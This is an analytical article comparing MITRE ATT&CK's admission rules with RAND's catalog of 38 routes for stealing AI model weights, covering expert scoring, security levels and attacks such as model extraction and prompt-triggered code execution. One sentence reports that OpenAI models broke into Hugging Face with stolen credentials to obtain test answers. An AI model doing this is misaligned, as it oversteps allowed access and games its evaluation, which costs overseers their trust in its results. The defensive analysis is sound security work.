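# Observed and hypothesized attacks in threat lists: evidence standards in MITRE ATT&amp;CK and AI weight-theft catalogs

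## What a threat list is and what its evidence standard decides

A threat list, or threat taxonomy, is a structured catalog of ways attackers operate or could operate. Each entry names and describes one method of attack, usually with examples and countermeasures. The list's evidence standard is the rule for what proof an entry needs before the compilers add it.

Compilers of threat lists differ in how much evidence they require. MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, maintains ATT&CK, a list of intruders' methods, and according to its *Contribute* page accepts only behavior from real intrusions. RAND (2024), a US policy research organization, listed ways to steal the weights of AI models and also included routes that experts judged likely or said attackers had used in secret. A company that plans its security from one of these lists may therefore prepare for attacks that the other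 omits.

Defenders use threat lists to write detections, which are rules that search a network's records for traces of a given behavior. Testers use them to copy the documented habits of a particular group of attackers and see whether the defenders notice. Planners use them to set security requirements, such as where an organization keeps its most sensitive data and who may enter the room. A detection rule is fairly easy to write and remove, but a planner's decisions tend to cost more and last longer, so a mistake in the list hurts planners differently.

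Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and they hold its capabilities. RAND's case for guarding them is that running a stolen model costs far less than training one. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power and a lot of data and expertise; RAND cites estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense but still needs the model's architecture (its structure before training), which is easier to steal than the weights and which the thief may be able to infer from them. The thief also needs hardware to run the model, and RAND put the cost of running one at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The stolen copy works without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and the developer cannot recall it.

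### ATT&CK and the RAND catalog

ATT&CK began in 2013 as a tool for an experiment on MITRE's own network. One team imitated known intruders, another tried to catch them, and both needed the same words for what intruders do. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) reports that the main measure of success was how well the defenders detected documented behavior. ATT&CK's unit is the technique, a way for an attacker to achieve a short-term goal, or "tactic". In an example from MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, the tactic is getting login credentials, a technique is extracting credentials that the computer has stored, and a sub-technique is extracting them from one particular store. A "procedure" is what a real intruder did and with which tool, and MITRE files procedures under the technique as examples of its use. The first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques.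 According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20, dated October 13, 2026, has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise networks, with separate lists for mobile devices and industrial control systems. Its readers are mostly defenders and testers, along with analysts who study attacking groups and engineers who choose security tools. MITRE counts users in 226 countries and territories.

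RAND wrote its catalog to work out what it would take to protect the weights of frontier models, meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced of their time. It was written for security teams at AI companies and the policymakers who deal with them. The catalog lists 38 attack vectors, which are routes by which an attacker gets closer to the weights or takes them. They fall into nine categories and range from exploiting out-of-date software through bribery and wiretaps to armed break-in and military takeover. The catalog omits attacks on AI systems that are unlikely to help a weight thief, such as corrupting the training data. With the help of experts, RAND scored each vector from 1 to 5 for how likely a single operation using it would be to succeed. It gave separate scores for five classes of attacker, called operational capacities, from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the best-resourced states).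 The scores helped RAND set five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the attackers of the same number. As a starting rule, RAND introduces a countermeasure at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the vector it counters.

The two lists divide attacks at different levels of detail, so ATT&CK's greater length doesn't mean it covers far more. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the company of one of RAND's co-authors, describes RAND's 38 vectors as "meaningfully distinct", but they are also very broad. A single vector covers all of social engineering, from mass phishing emails to tailored deception of one executive. ATT&CK divides attacks much more finely and covers everything an intruder does on a network, whatever the goal. It is also incomplete by design. Strom and colleagues state that it is not an exhaustive list of ways to attack software.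 RAND's team drew on ATT&CK but built its own structure, because its purpose was different and many of its readers would not be security specialists.

### Observed, proof of concept, hypothesized

Hotel locks show how the evidence for an attack can build up. An engineer might reason that, since the hotel's own equipment can open an electronic lock, a stranger with the right homemade device might open it too. Nobody has built the device. At this stage the attack is hypothesized, meaning that people judge it possible or likely but know of no real attacker who has used it. A hypothesized attack can rest on anything from an idle guess to an argument that every expert in the field accepts.

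Next, somebody builds the device and shows that it opens the lock. This is a proof of concept, a demonstration by researchers that an attack works under stated conditions. Such a flaw in Onity locks became public at Black Hat, a security conference. A demonstration on one model of lock, by a person nobody interrupts, doesn't show whether the attack works on other models or in a busy corridor, or whether any burglar would bother to use it.

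RAND records that a burglar with a homemade device opened Onity's locks and broke into dozens of hotel rooms. That made the attack observed, meaning that a real attacker had used it in a real operation, according to a source that others can assess. If an official tells an interviewer that a state has secretly used some method, the official may well be right, but outsiders cannot check who saw what. Such testimony can be a good reason to list the method, but it does not make the method observed.

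"Observed" and "hypothesized" describe what people know about an attack, so attackers may already be using one that is labeled hypothesized. If a burglar had found the Onity flaw first and secretly used it to rob rooms, the engineer would still have called the attack hypothetical.

The label also depends on how broadly the compiler draws the entry. RAND files the Onity burglaries under a vector it calls evasion of physical access control systems. Under the same heading, it describes how researchers at the security firm F-Secure copied hotel master keys by exploiting a flaw in a different lock system, Assa Abloy's Vision. RAND mentions no burglar who used that flaw, so on its account the attack on Vision is a proof of concept, even though the vector as a whole counts as observed. It is easier to find a real case that fits a broad entry, so a reader who sees "observed" beside one learns little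 about any particular method under it.

### The two errors

Between the conference talk and the first burglary, a hotel owner could not know whether thieves would use the demonstrated attack. The repair required new hardware in every affected lock, and for months Onity refused to pay for the replacement circuit boards. If the owner's list of break-in methods included the demonstration, she might spend a lot of money to prevent a burglary that nobody would attempt. If the list left it out, her rooms would stay open to the first thief who read about the talk. An evidence standard trades off the risk of listing a method that nobody will use against the risk of omitting one that somebody will.

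The Onity case makes leaving an attack off a threat list seem worse than including one that never happens, but in that case burglars did use the flaw. Flaws that researchers demonstrated and criminals ignored leave no police reports and make poor anecdotes. A fair comparison of the two errors needs to include both flaws that criminals used and flaws they ignored.

Listing too much uses up attention as well as money, and defenders have too little attention even for attacks known to happen. Strom and colleagues discuss ipconfig, a Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. Intruders run it to find out where they are, so MITRE lists the behavior. Administrators also run it constantly, and an alert for each use would overwhelm analysts. For such reasons, Strom and colleagues call it unrealistic to cover every ATT&CK technique. If a security team cannot deal with every observed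 behavior, each speculative entry takes time away from behaviors that real intruders use.

An unnecessary entry in RAND's catalog can lead to an unnecessary security requirement. Eight of the 38 vectors score 1 for the three weaker classes of attacker and above 1 for OC4 or OC5. RAND infers that a system meant to resist those stronger attackers needs specific measures that a system meant to resist only the weaker ones does not. If the experts scored one of the eight too high for the stronger attackers, a company trying to resist them would pay for protection it doesn't need.

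A missing entry is harder to notice than a superfluous one, which someone can question when it appears in a budget. The victim discovers the omission only after an attack, and only by finding out how the attacker got in. MITRE's *Get Started* page advises readers not to limit themselves to the ATT&CK matrix, because attackers may have methods that nobody has documented yet, and it suggests that organizations record techniques they observe themselves. RAND's list is more permissive, but its team also assumes that further vectors exist which security experts do not know. Even a loose standard admits only attacks that experts have heard about or can imagine, and some attackers will know of others.

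Raising the evidence standard keeps more unworkable attacks off a threat list but also leaves out more workable ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Better evidence can reduce both errors because it helps the compiler tell which attacks would work. When the evidence is poor, the right standard depends on who will read the list. Someone writing detections needs to know what real intruders do and what traces they leave, and a guess about a future attack gives them little to search for. Someone deciding how to store model weights has to consider attacks that haven't been observed, because a theft needs to succeed only once. MITRE and RAND could therefore both be right to use the standards they do.

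### Seen anywhere, and seen against model weights

Even a well-documented attack may not matter to a particular defender, and MITRE tells its readers that not every technique will apply to them. This matters more for model weights, because people often confuse whether a real attacker has ever used an attack with whether one has used it to steal a frontier model's weights. An attack can be well documented against other targets without ever having been used for that purpose.

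RAND writes that its vectors "are not merely theoretical" and that real attackers have used the vast majority of them. That is an answer to the first question. For each candidate RAND looked for successful use against digital systems in general, and most of its examples have nothing to do with AI:

- Attackers reached the payment systems of the retailer Target through the company that serviced its heating and air conditioning.
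- The breach at LastPass, which stores people's passwords, started from a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for it had been out for more than two years.
- Men posing as overnight janitors put devices that record keystrokes on computers at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank.

An AI company should take all of these seriously. None of the victims lost model weights.

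RAND had very little evidence on the second question when it wrote. It knew of at least one leading model, perhaps two, whose weights had leaked and could not be recovered, and cited press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. One or two leaks cannot supply the evidence for 38 routes. A catalog that required a yes to the second question would have been almost empty, and a defender could have concluded almost nothing from that, because few companies had such weights to lose and they had not had them for long. Attacks on AI companies do not settle the question either. ITPro reported in *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* that in July 2026 OpenAI's own models used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to break into the AI platform Hugging Face, but they were looking for the answers to a test, not for weights.

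For most routes, the evidence comes from attacks on other targets, and some of it applies to weight theft better than the rest. Evidence about phishing should apply almost unchanged, since employees of AI companies have passwords and inboxes like anyone else's. Evidence about side channels needs more care. A side channel is information that a working device gives off unintentionally, such as through timing, power use or radio emission. Real attackers have exploited such leaks. By RAND's account, the CIA studied what an Egyptian cipher machine gave off and then picked it up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. But frontier weights run to terabytes, and side channels are slow. At an assumed rate of one kilobyte per second, a terabyte would take about 32 years to leak. Many experts therefore consider the direct theft of full weights by this route infeasible. A 32-byte key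 that decrypts the weights would leak at the same rate in a fraction of a second, and RAND keeps side channels on its list largely because of such indirect uses. The CIA case is decent evidence that an attacker could steal a key this way, but very weak evidence that one could steal the weights themselves.

A demonstration can also involve a relevant target without being an observed attack. Anyone allowed to query a model can try to work out its weights from the answers, which RAND calls model extraction. Using ordinary customer access, researchers recovered the embedding matrix, the block of weights that turns tokens into lists of numbers, from several OpenAI models. This was a proof of concept on exactly the kind of system a weight thief would target, but no thief was involved. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how far the method could go, from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible",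 and part of the doubt was whether a portion of the weights would be useful to a thief. The OpenAI models are a more relevant target than the cipher machine, but the attacker in the cipher machine case was more relevant. A list with a single "observed" column would record only the difference in attackers.

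## Incident reports and the ATT&CK admission rule

An ATT&CK technique should be something a real intruder has done, and MITRE mostly learns of it second-hand. A victim or a security company discovers an intrusion, investigators work out what the intruder did, and somebody publishes an account. MITRE's staff then match each step in the account to the techniques on the list. According to Strom and colleagues, ATT&CK draws largely on such public reports, mostly about suspected "advanced persistent threats". These are skilled groups, many working for governments, that pursue a chosen target over a long period.

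For years, though, MITRE's published method allowed a behavior onto the list even if nobody had reported an attacker using it.

### Four grades of use

Strom and colleagues described the method in July 2018 and revised their paper in March 2020. In both editions they sort the evidence that attackers use a behavior into four grades:

- Reported: public sources describe attackers using it.
- Reported, non-public: private sources describe attackers using it, while public sources show only that the behavior exists.
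- Underreported: attackers are probably using it, but for some reason nobody reports it. There may be circumstantial evidence that is too sensitive to collect or pass on.
- Unreported: no source, public or private, describes attackers using it. New methods published by red teams, the testers who attack an organization with its permission, can fall into this grade.

MITRE could admit a behavior from any of the four categories. Its staff used their discretion for underreported behaviors and considered how credible the source was. For unreported ones, they considered how useful the behavior would be to attackers and how likely attackers were to adopt it.

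Only the first grade gives outsiders a report they can check. With non-public reports, MITRE can assess the evidence, but its readers have to trust its assessment. An unreported behavior is at best a proof of concept, and admitting one because it looks useful takes expert judgment, which RAND also relied on. ATT&CK's written rules in 2020 were therefore closer to those of the RAND catalog than its reputation suggests. The gap may still have been wide in practice, since Strom and colleagues do not say how many techniques MITRE admitted on the fourth grade.

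The exception was practical because attackers sometimes adopt methods that red teams have published, and a new way around a widely used defense was an obvious candidate. Red teamers may never see a real intruder at work, but they can explain how a method is done. If a list adds methods only after a reported intrusion, defenders can't learn about a method from the list until someone has already been attacked with it.

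The 2020 revision kept the exception, so it was not an oversight from ATT&CK's early days. The four grades read almost identically in the two editions, even though the revision added much elsewhere, including a ban on leaked and classified material.

### The stricter rule

By July 2026, MITRE had removed the exception from its instructions to contributors. On its Contribute page, MITRE rules out "hypothetical techniques, lab-only proofs of concept" and behaviors that only red teams have used. Anyone who proposes a technique must describe the behavior, supply references or other evidence of where real adversaries used it, and explain how it differs from the closest existing technique.

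This excludes the unreported grade. The middle two grades may partly qualify. MITRE prioritizes contributions with clear public references, but it will also look at "other evidence" for a new technique, so a private report could presumably support one. It is unclear whether circumstantial evidence would be enough.

The rule probably changed between 2020 and July 2026, but it is hard to say exactly when. A third party's copy of the ATT&CK site has an older, undated wording of the page, in which MITRE invites "additional techniques" and asks for any references or knowledge about how a behavior works and how attackers used it, with none of the exclusions. That wording mentions sub-techniques, which MITRE introduced in 2020, so the stricter rule probably came later. MITRE's *Changelog* records an update to the contribute page in July 2020 without describing it, and no entry up to November 2025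 announces a stricter rule. The archive of old ATT&CK versions does not help, because since September 2025 it has redirected readers from old resource pages to the latest ones.

MITRE gives no reason for it, but workload is a plausible one. MITRE used to warn contributors that a reply might take about a week, and it now warns that it may not reply to every submission. Refusing any submission without a real attacker behind it would be a quick way to shorten the queue. But this is a guess, and MITRE may have just wanted its rule to match what most users already believed.

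MITRE's public statements are also not fully consistent. In August 2026, MITRE still wrote on its Frequently Asked Questions page that it uses public research on new techniques that closely resemble what adversaries commonly do, because new methods "often get used in the wild quickly". That page and the Contribute page both refer readers to the paper by Strom and colleagues, which MITRE continues to present as an authoritative source on how it maintains ATT&CK. According to the paper, MITRE may admit a behavior with no known use, which the Contribute page forbids.

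MITRE may now use research only to improve entries for behavior that attackers already use, which would reconcile the two. MITRE says on its Contribute page that many contributions strengthen existing entries, which is consistent with this reading. But the reason given in the FAQ, that new methods spread quickly, is a reason to list methods before anyone has used them.

More likely, the FAQ is out of date. It still describes ATT&CK as having two parts, enterprise and mobile, although MITRE published a third, for industrial control systems, in 2020. The Contribute page is more specific about admission and is the better guide to what MITRE adds now. However, MITRE does not say there that it has reviewed the techniques it admitted under the earlier method, so the page is less reliable for older entries. The examples and references on a technique's own page are the place to check whether it has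 been observed.

### How MITRE judges a report

Strom and colleagues apply a stricter standard to claims that a named group used a technique than to listing the technique itself. Each claim about a group should cite a public source that explains how the group used the technique, so that readers can trace the information and judge it. They prefer original reports to second-hand accounts. Security companies' blogs are the most common source, but personal blogs and Twitter posts are acceptable if MITRE considers them reliable. A report can also support listing a technique when nobody has identified the intruders.

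To decide whether a report is reliable, Strom and colleagues ask six questions:

1. Is the source consistent with itself and with other information?
2. Has it reported reliably in the past?
3. Do security analysts widely use, respect and cite it?
4. Does it contain spelling or grammatical errors?
5. Is the analysis sound, with its evidence, confidence and gaps stated, or does it make leaps?
6. Do other sources corroborate it?

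These questions are sensible but not equally informative. The second and third depend on reputation, so an unknown author with good evidence will have a harder time than an established company. Spelling is weak evidence of whether an intrusion happened. Corroboration is strong evidence when two teams investigated separately, but almost none when the second only repeated the first, which is one reason to insist on original reports.

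MITRE does not base its threat intelligence on leaked or classified material from any company or government. Strom and colleagues do not explain this ban. MITRE may exclude classified material because most readers could never see the source, but that cannot fully explain the ban on leaks, which anyone may be able to read once they are out. The ban excludes leaked files even when they are the best available evidence of what a government's hackers can do. MITRE would probably also reject an expert's word that a state has secretly used a method, because readers cannot trace it, although RAND was willing to consider such claims.

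MITRE's analysts are also supposed to avoid filling gaps in a report with assumptions. Suppose investigators write that an intruder's malware received commands over HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages. HTTP traffic usually uses port 80 (a port is a numbered channel for network connections), but intruders sometimes choose another, so the analyst should not assume port 80. If the report says the traffic used port 8088, the analyst records two behaviors, the use of a web protocol and the use of an unusual port. In general, an analyst should record a technique only if the report states it or if the intrusion could not have happened any other way.

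This caution protects readers from invented detail, but it also makes ATT&CK's record of a group's actions a minimum. If investigators left a step out of their report, perhaps because it seemed too ordinary to mention, it will be missing from the group's profile too.

### Process injection and SQL injection

A behavior needs more than evidence of use to get its own entry in ATT&CK. Strom and colleagues show this by applying the method to two attacks that real attackers use.

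Process injection means running malicious code inside a harmless program that is already running. The intruder's program gets access to the harmless one, loads code into it and makes it run that code. A defender looking through the list of running programs sees nothing unfamiliar. The injected code may also gain the permissions of the program it runs in.

Many groups use process injection, and many of their tools do it for them. Strom and colleagues also find that defenders need to treat it differently from related methods. Those methods put a new program on the disk or change a setting so that the code starts in a new process, and either step gives defenders something to find. Detecting process injection generally requires live data on how running programs interact, and blocking it is difficult because legitimate software also uses it. They conclude that it deserves its own technique, which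 they file under two tactics, avoiding defenses and gaining higher permissions. In 2018 they described its variations within a single entry, but in 2020 they recommended making them sub-techniques.

SQL injection is an attack on websites that pass a visitor's input to a database without proper checks. For instance, an attacker types database commands into a login form and the database runs them, which can let the attacker alter records or get into the server. The weakness is common in many kinds of web applications, and attackers have used it to break into public web servers. SQL injection easily passes the evidence test, but Strom and colleagues decide not to make it a separate technique.

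ATT&CK does not list SQL injection as a separate technique because it is one of many ways to exploit a flaw in internet-facing software, which ATT&CK already covers under Exploit Public-Facing Application. Attackers can write the malicious input in many ways, but defenders look for it in the same logs and prevent it with the same careful programming. ATT&CK therefore includes SQL injection as a detail of the existing technique and leaves the specifics to other catalogs, such as MITRE's lists of attack patterns (CAPEC) and software weaknesses (CWE).

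Evidence does limit what the entry covers. An intruder already inside a network could use SQL injection to move from one machine to another, and Strom and colleagues discuss what traces this would leave. But reports of such movement were scarce, so Strom and colleagues recommend including SQL injection only as a way in from outside.

No ATT&CK technique is named for SQL injection, so a reader who searches the technique names could wrongly conclude that attackers don't use it. The number of techniques can also mislead, because it depends on how MITRE groups behaviors as well as on how many behaviors investigators have seen. A rise in the total doesn't necessarily mean that attackers have become more inventive.

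### The case for observed behavior, and its limits

Strom and colleagues argue that tying ATT&CK to incidents keeps it focused on threats that defenders are likely to face. Otherwise, they say, the list could include theoretical techniques that defenders are unlikely to see because the techniques are hard to use or achieve little.

The admission rule has considerable merit. An incident shows that an attacker with a real goal chose the method over the alternatives and used it on a network without the owners' consent. Incidents also provide details of tools and traces that testers and detection writers can use.

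The argument is weaker when applied to future attacks. Attackers may neglect a method because it is impractical or because an easier one still works. In the second case, they may start using it as soon as defenders block the easier one. A strict rule then delays the warning until somebody reports an attack, and the delay grows if the first victims keep quiet.

Strom and colleagues write that "the vast majority of incidents discovered are not reported publicly", and that excludes intrusions nobody has discovered. They still see unpublished incidents as a resource. A company can often describe what intruders did without revealing its identity or losses, and such contributions can show that a technique exists and how common it is. MITRE considered this kind of circumstantial evidence when it added new information to ATT&CK, but the evidence helps only where the victim is willing to talk to MITRE.

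Published reports also cover some platforms better than others. Strom and colleagues note that investigators report fewer intrusions by persistent groups on Linux and Mac computers than on Windows. To compensate, MITRE could use evidence from other attackers, provided their behavior fitted the way persistent groups usually operate. In the FAQ, MITRE still specifically requests Mac and Linux contributions. A company that runs mostly on Linux therefore should not infer from the small number of reports that it faces less risk. Missing reports suggest an absence of attacks only to the extent that someone was looking for them and would have published what they found.

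MITRE's *ATT&CK Sightings* describes another bias, toward techniques that are "new and interesting" or that come to mind more easily. To counter it, MITRE asked organizations for raw sightings, preferably direct ones, meaning data from an investigation that shows an attacker carrying out a technique. The bias probably harms estimates of frequency more than the list itself, because even a dull technique needs only one good report to be listed, though many other uses of it may never be published.

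### Coverage and checklists

In a section added to the 2020 edition, Strom and colleagues describe ATT&CK as a record of known behavior and a baseline that everyone should know about, and they warn against using it as a checklist of defenses to build. A security manager might use it that way because every entry has, or should have, a real attacker behind it. Security vendors encourage the habit by advertising how many techniques their products cover.

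Much of what intruders do looks normal, such as running the network command ipconfig or using valid accounts, a technique in which they log in with a real employee's credentials. Defenders should record logins and check context such as the hour or the machine, instead of raising an alert for each one. Strom and colleagues suggest that for some techniques, a record that analysts can consult later may be enough coverage.

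One technique can contain many procedures. A team that watches for ipconfig may mark the corresponding technique as covered, but it will miss an intruder who gets the same information with Get-NetIPConfiguration. Defenders cannot know every such variation in advance, so Strom and colleagues say that anyone who claims to cover a technique should be able to name the procedures they cover. They recommend a continuing cycle in which an organization studies how attackers behave, builds defenses, tests them and improves them.

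### Fields with few known attackers

A rule that requires real attacks is hard to apply in a field where nobody has recorded any. Strom and colleagues discussed this problem in 2020, in a section that the first edition lacks, using the example of building automation, the systems that control equipment such as heating and elevators. There may be no reports because nobody collects and publishes the data, or because no attackers are active there. In either case, someone compiling a threat list can still use ATT&CK's method of arranging behaviors by the attacker's goals, but much of the content may have to come from theory or from red teams.

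They regard such a list as valid and potentially useful, but not as an ATT&CK model, because MITRE bases ATT&CK on behavior seen in use. They also withhold the name from lists whose subject lies outside computer networks. AMITT, the Credibility Coalition's catalog of misinformation methods, applies ATT&CK's method to influence campaigns. A list like AMITT can meet ATT&CK's standard of evidence and still not be ATT&CK.

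Model weight theft resembles the building-automation case because RAND knew of so few leaks. Under MITRE's current rule, RAND could have kept routes such as phishing, which attackers have long used against other targets. It would have had to drop routes known mainly from demonstrations, such as inferring a model's weights from its answers, regardless of how dangerous its experts thought they were.

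Under Strom and colleagues' reasoning, RAND could include both observed and hypothesized attacks, as long as nobody mistook its catalog for an ATT&CK list. This depends on readers knowing what evidence ATT&CK requires. Compilers can also label the evidence for each entry, as some later lists for 5G networks and AI systems do.

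## Expert judgment and the RAND catalog of weight-theft routes

Anyone who proposes a technique for ATT&CK must now show that a real adversary has used it. RAND looked for the same kind of evidence when it compiled its 38 attack vectors, but it had a fallback for cases where it found none. Its researchers gathered candidate vectors from the literature and from expert interviews, then searched for a successful real attack behind each one. They kept a vector if it met any one of three conditions:

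- They found evidence that somebody had used it successfully in the real world.
- A majority of the experts who commented on it considered it nascent but likely. RAND gives several of its AI-specific vectors as examples.
- More than one expert testified that real attacks had happened, although the evidence was not public. This covered a few advanced methods that some states use.

Experts can vote a vector onto the list even if nobody has ever used it. This takes only a majority of those who commented on that vector, so if three people commented, two votes would be enough. RAND doesn't publish how many people commented on each vector, but when scoring the list, most experts gave feedback on only a minority of it. Testimony is stronger in one way, since the witness claims that the attack happened, but RAND doesn't say who testified.

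RAND also does not mark which condition each vector met. A reader has to infer it from the examples in the appendix.

### The panel

RAND lists 32 interviews (its concluding chapter gives the number as 31):

- 8 senior information-security staff at frontier AI companies
- 6 other senior staff at those companies
- 6 government national-security personnel who specialize in information security
- 6 prominent experts from the information-security industry
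- 4 independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organizations
- 2 specialists in insider threats, meaning attacks by people who already have access

Of the 32 experts, 18 worked or had worked at a frontier AI organization. They would know how researchers actually handle weights, which outsiders can only guess at. Many of them also had a stake in the answer, because their employers would have to pay for the security measures and work under them. Only six were government specialists, the group most likely to know about secret state operations, and that is a small number when a condition for admission to the catalog depends on such knowledge.

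The interviewers began by asking which attacks AI companies should address, which ones the companies underrated, and whether the expert knew of public examples, especially for the more controversial vectors. They asked later experts about disputed vectors that earlier experts had raised. They also asked whom else they should interview. Asking for referrals is a sensible way to find people in a secretive field, but experts tend to recommend people they know, so the panel may have been more like-minded than the field as a whole.

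### How many vectors have a real attack behind them

Although experts can vote to add attack vectors to RAND's list, RAND maintains that attackers have used the vast majority of the vectors on it. Its appendix gives enough examples to check this claim.

The result depends on the counting rule. Suppose a vector has a direct example if RAND describes at least one case that fits the vector's own definition, in which somebody other than a researcher or tester attacked a real target. The target need not have anything to do with AI, and RAND's account of each case stands. Flaws, tools and experiments don't qualify if no attacker used them. By this rule, 32 of the 38 vectors have a direct example. Five have only demonstrations or reported flaws, and one has only an analogy:

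| Vector without a direct example | Evidence offered instead |
|---|---|
| Existing vulnerabilities in machine-learning software and hardware | Reported flaws in TorchServe, MLflow and other widely used tools |
| Prompt-triggered code execution | A manipulated prompt that made the MathGPT application run unintended code; a flaw that NVIDIA's own testers found in LangChain |
| Model extraction | Researchers' recovery of embedding matrices from OpenAI models; a Microsoft testing tool; an analogy with mobile-phone keys |
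| Model distillation (training a new model to imitate the target's answers) | The same Microsoft tool; an academic study |
| Penetration of physical hardware security | Methods such as freezing memory chips or firing a laser at a transistor |
| Organizationally approved access | Carnivore, an internet wiretap that the FBI used with court authorization |

Carnivore is only an analogy because it involved a court order, whereas the vector concerns leaders who knowingly let an attacker in, for example in return for payment.

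RAND supplied similar or analogous examples wherever it lacked direct evidence, so no vector visibly rests on expert testimony alone. Some vectors may still have been included because of such testimony. The attacks on secure hardware are a plausible candidate, since RAND says they are within reach of skilled state actors but names no state that has carried one out.

Some of these classifications are debatable. Attackers exploited flaws in Ray, a framework that many AI companies use, to access sensitive data and steal computing power. RAND files this under deliberate supply-chain compromise, but the flaws were already in the software, so the case better fits the vector for existing vulnerabilities. Moving it would raise the count to 33. Also counting MathGPT would raise it to 34, though RAND does not say whether the person it calls "the attacker" meant any harm.

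The evidence for three of the 32 is also weaker than it looks. For extortion, it consists of accusations against Russia and reports that China coerces exiles. For organizational leverage, in which an attacker uses an investment or partnership to get into a company, it is a US Justice Department accusation against Huawei.

The third is direct access to zero-days at scale. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and a state might obtain many at once by requiring researchers to report their discoveries to it. RAND cites a Chinese law that does this and adds that the government reportedly exploits the information. But the press described the law as new in 2021, and the report cited for the exploitation dates from 2017, so it can't show what China did with disclosures under that law. RAND also describes a real case in which Chinese groups obtained and used a flaw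 known to the US National Security Agency, but that case involved a single flaw, while the vector involves dozens.

Without those three, the count falls to 29. Anywhere between 29 and 34, "vast majority" is a fair description.

Most of the vectors without a direct example are in the AI-specific category, where only one of five has one, compared with 31 of 33 in the other categories. RAND could therefore have applied something close to MITRE's present rule and kept most of its catalog. Expert judgment probably made little difference to which vectors are on the list, but it matters much more for the scores.

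By contrast, RAND describes people recovering model weights only under model extraction, where researchers recovered part of a model. Its introduction mentions the leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models, but the appendix does not list them as examples of any vector. No entry describes an attacker taking the full weights of a frontier model.

### Side channels, supply chains and AI accelerators

Side channels count as observed because the CIA eavesdropped on an Egyptian cipher machine. Much of the other evidence comes from laboratories. In one experiment, researchers used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room by measuring electrical emissions. In another, from 2023, researchers identified passwords by listening to typing through a phone's microphone.

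RAND warns that AI accelerators such as graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that perform most of an AI model's calculations, may leak information about weights through temperature, sound, power use or shared resources. It cites studies showing that information can leak between GPUs in one system, or between programs that share a GPU, but it cites no attacker who has used such a leak. Its evidence for the side-channel vector therefore includes a real attack involving the cipher machine and experiments with some relevance to AI hardware, but no real attack on AI hardware.

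LeftoverLocals, a GPU flaw disclosed in January 2024, could let a malicious program read data that another program had left in the chip's memory. RAND notes that this data might include model weights. It lists the flaw under vulnerabilities in machine-learning systems and reports no theft that used it.

PyTorch, a popular framework for building AI models, is the best of RAND's three examples of supply-chain compromise of machine-learning tools. In December 2022, a malicious package replaced a component of its pre-release version and extracted sensitive data from the computers that installed it. The other two examples are the attacks on Ray and malicious code in shared notebooks on Google Colab, an online programming service. RAND defines the vector to include compromised GPU hardware, but all three examples concern software, so a reader who knows only that the vector has been used could easily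 overestimate the evidence for tampered accelerators. RAND cites hardware cases under its general supply-chain category, including alleged Chinese tampering with computer equipment, but none involves an accelerator.

Some of the references are also wrong. The note for LeftoverLocals leads to an article about PyTorch published a year before anyone disclosed the flaw. The note for Carnivore, the only example for its vector, leads to an FBI page about the spy Robert Hanssen. RAND also dates Soviet use of laser microphones to 1947, although nobody built a laser until 1960. These look like editing mistakes and hardly change the count, but two of them affect entries that already had little evidence.

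### From score to requirement

The feasibility scores depend on how RAND defines its five classes of attacking operation. OC1 is one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000. OC2 is a broadly capable individual with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 is ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider with far fewer resources but valuable access. OC4 is 100 people with a year and $10 million. OC5 is 1,000 people with several years, up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public.

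A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20 percent chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. The victim is an average technology company with only SL1 protection, plus any specific defense the vector is meant to defeat. An attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if other steps remain.

The estimates also reflect whether the attacker would be willing to carry out the attack, given the cost and risk. A low score can therefore mean that the attacker is unable or unwilling to do it. This makes the scores harder to interpret for an attack such as a military takeover, which a state may be capable of but avoid for fear of retaliation.

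These are some of the published scores:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Additional, less secure copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Organizational leverage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Intentional backdoors in access control | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

RAND's requirements for countering an attack start at the level where the attack's score first rises above 1. Bribery's score rises from 1 to 4 at OC3, and RAND first asks for an insider-threat program at SL3. Organizational leverage first scores above 1 at OC4, and RAND first asks for investor vetting at SL4. If the experts had given organizational leverage a 2 at OC3, this rule would have implied investor vetting at SL3.

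RAND worked with its experts to revise the levels the rule produced, accounting for how measures interact and the need for several layers of defense. The cutoff is still somewhat questionable. A vector with a 15 percent chance of success scores 1 and so counts as infeasible, but 15 percent is a lot when a single theft is irreversible. The scores also leave out repeated attempts, although RAND notes that total risk grows with their number. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 65 percent.

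The assumption about the victim has the opposite effect, because an attack that works against a company at SL1 might fail against one that already has everything in SL3. A score above 1 at OC4 therefore doesn't prove that a company at SL3 needs another measure. To show that, the experts would have had to score each class against a company that already met the level below.

### Where the experts disagreed

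The experts' views varied widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and unusual ways of reaching data or networks, but relatively little on ordinary digital attacks, such as running malicious code or stealing passwords. They also agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two strongest classes. RAND singles out side channels and direct access to zero-days at scale as drawing especially different opinions.

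Some of RAND's costliest requirements depend on one of the most disputed judgments, which concerns attackers' access to zero-days. Defenders can plan for an attacker with two of these unknown flaws by adding monitoring software and a few extra barriers, but an attacker with 50 may get through all of them. RAND asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and it explains the higher numbers partly by such attackers' access to zero-days. Side channels are a similar case. At SL4 the storage for the weights must withstand the simplest attacks on its emissions, and at SL5 RAND adds measures such as artificial noise and time delays.

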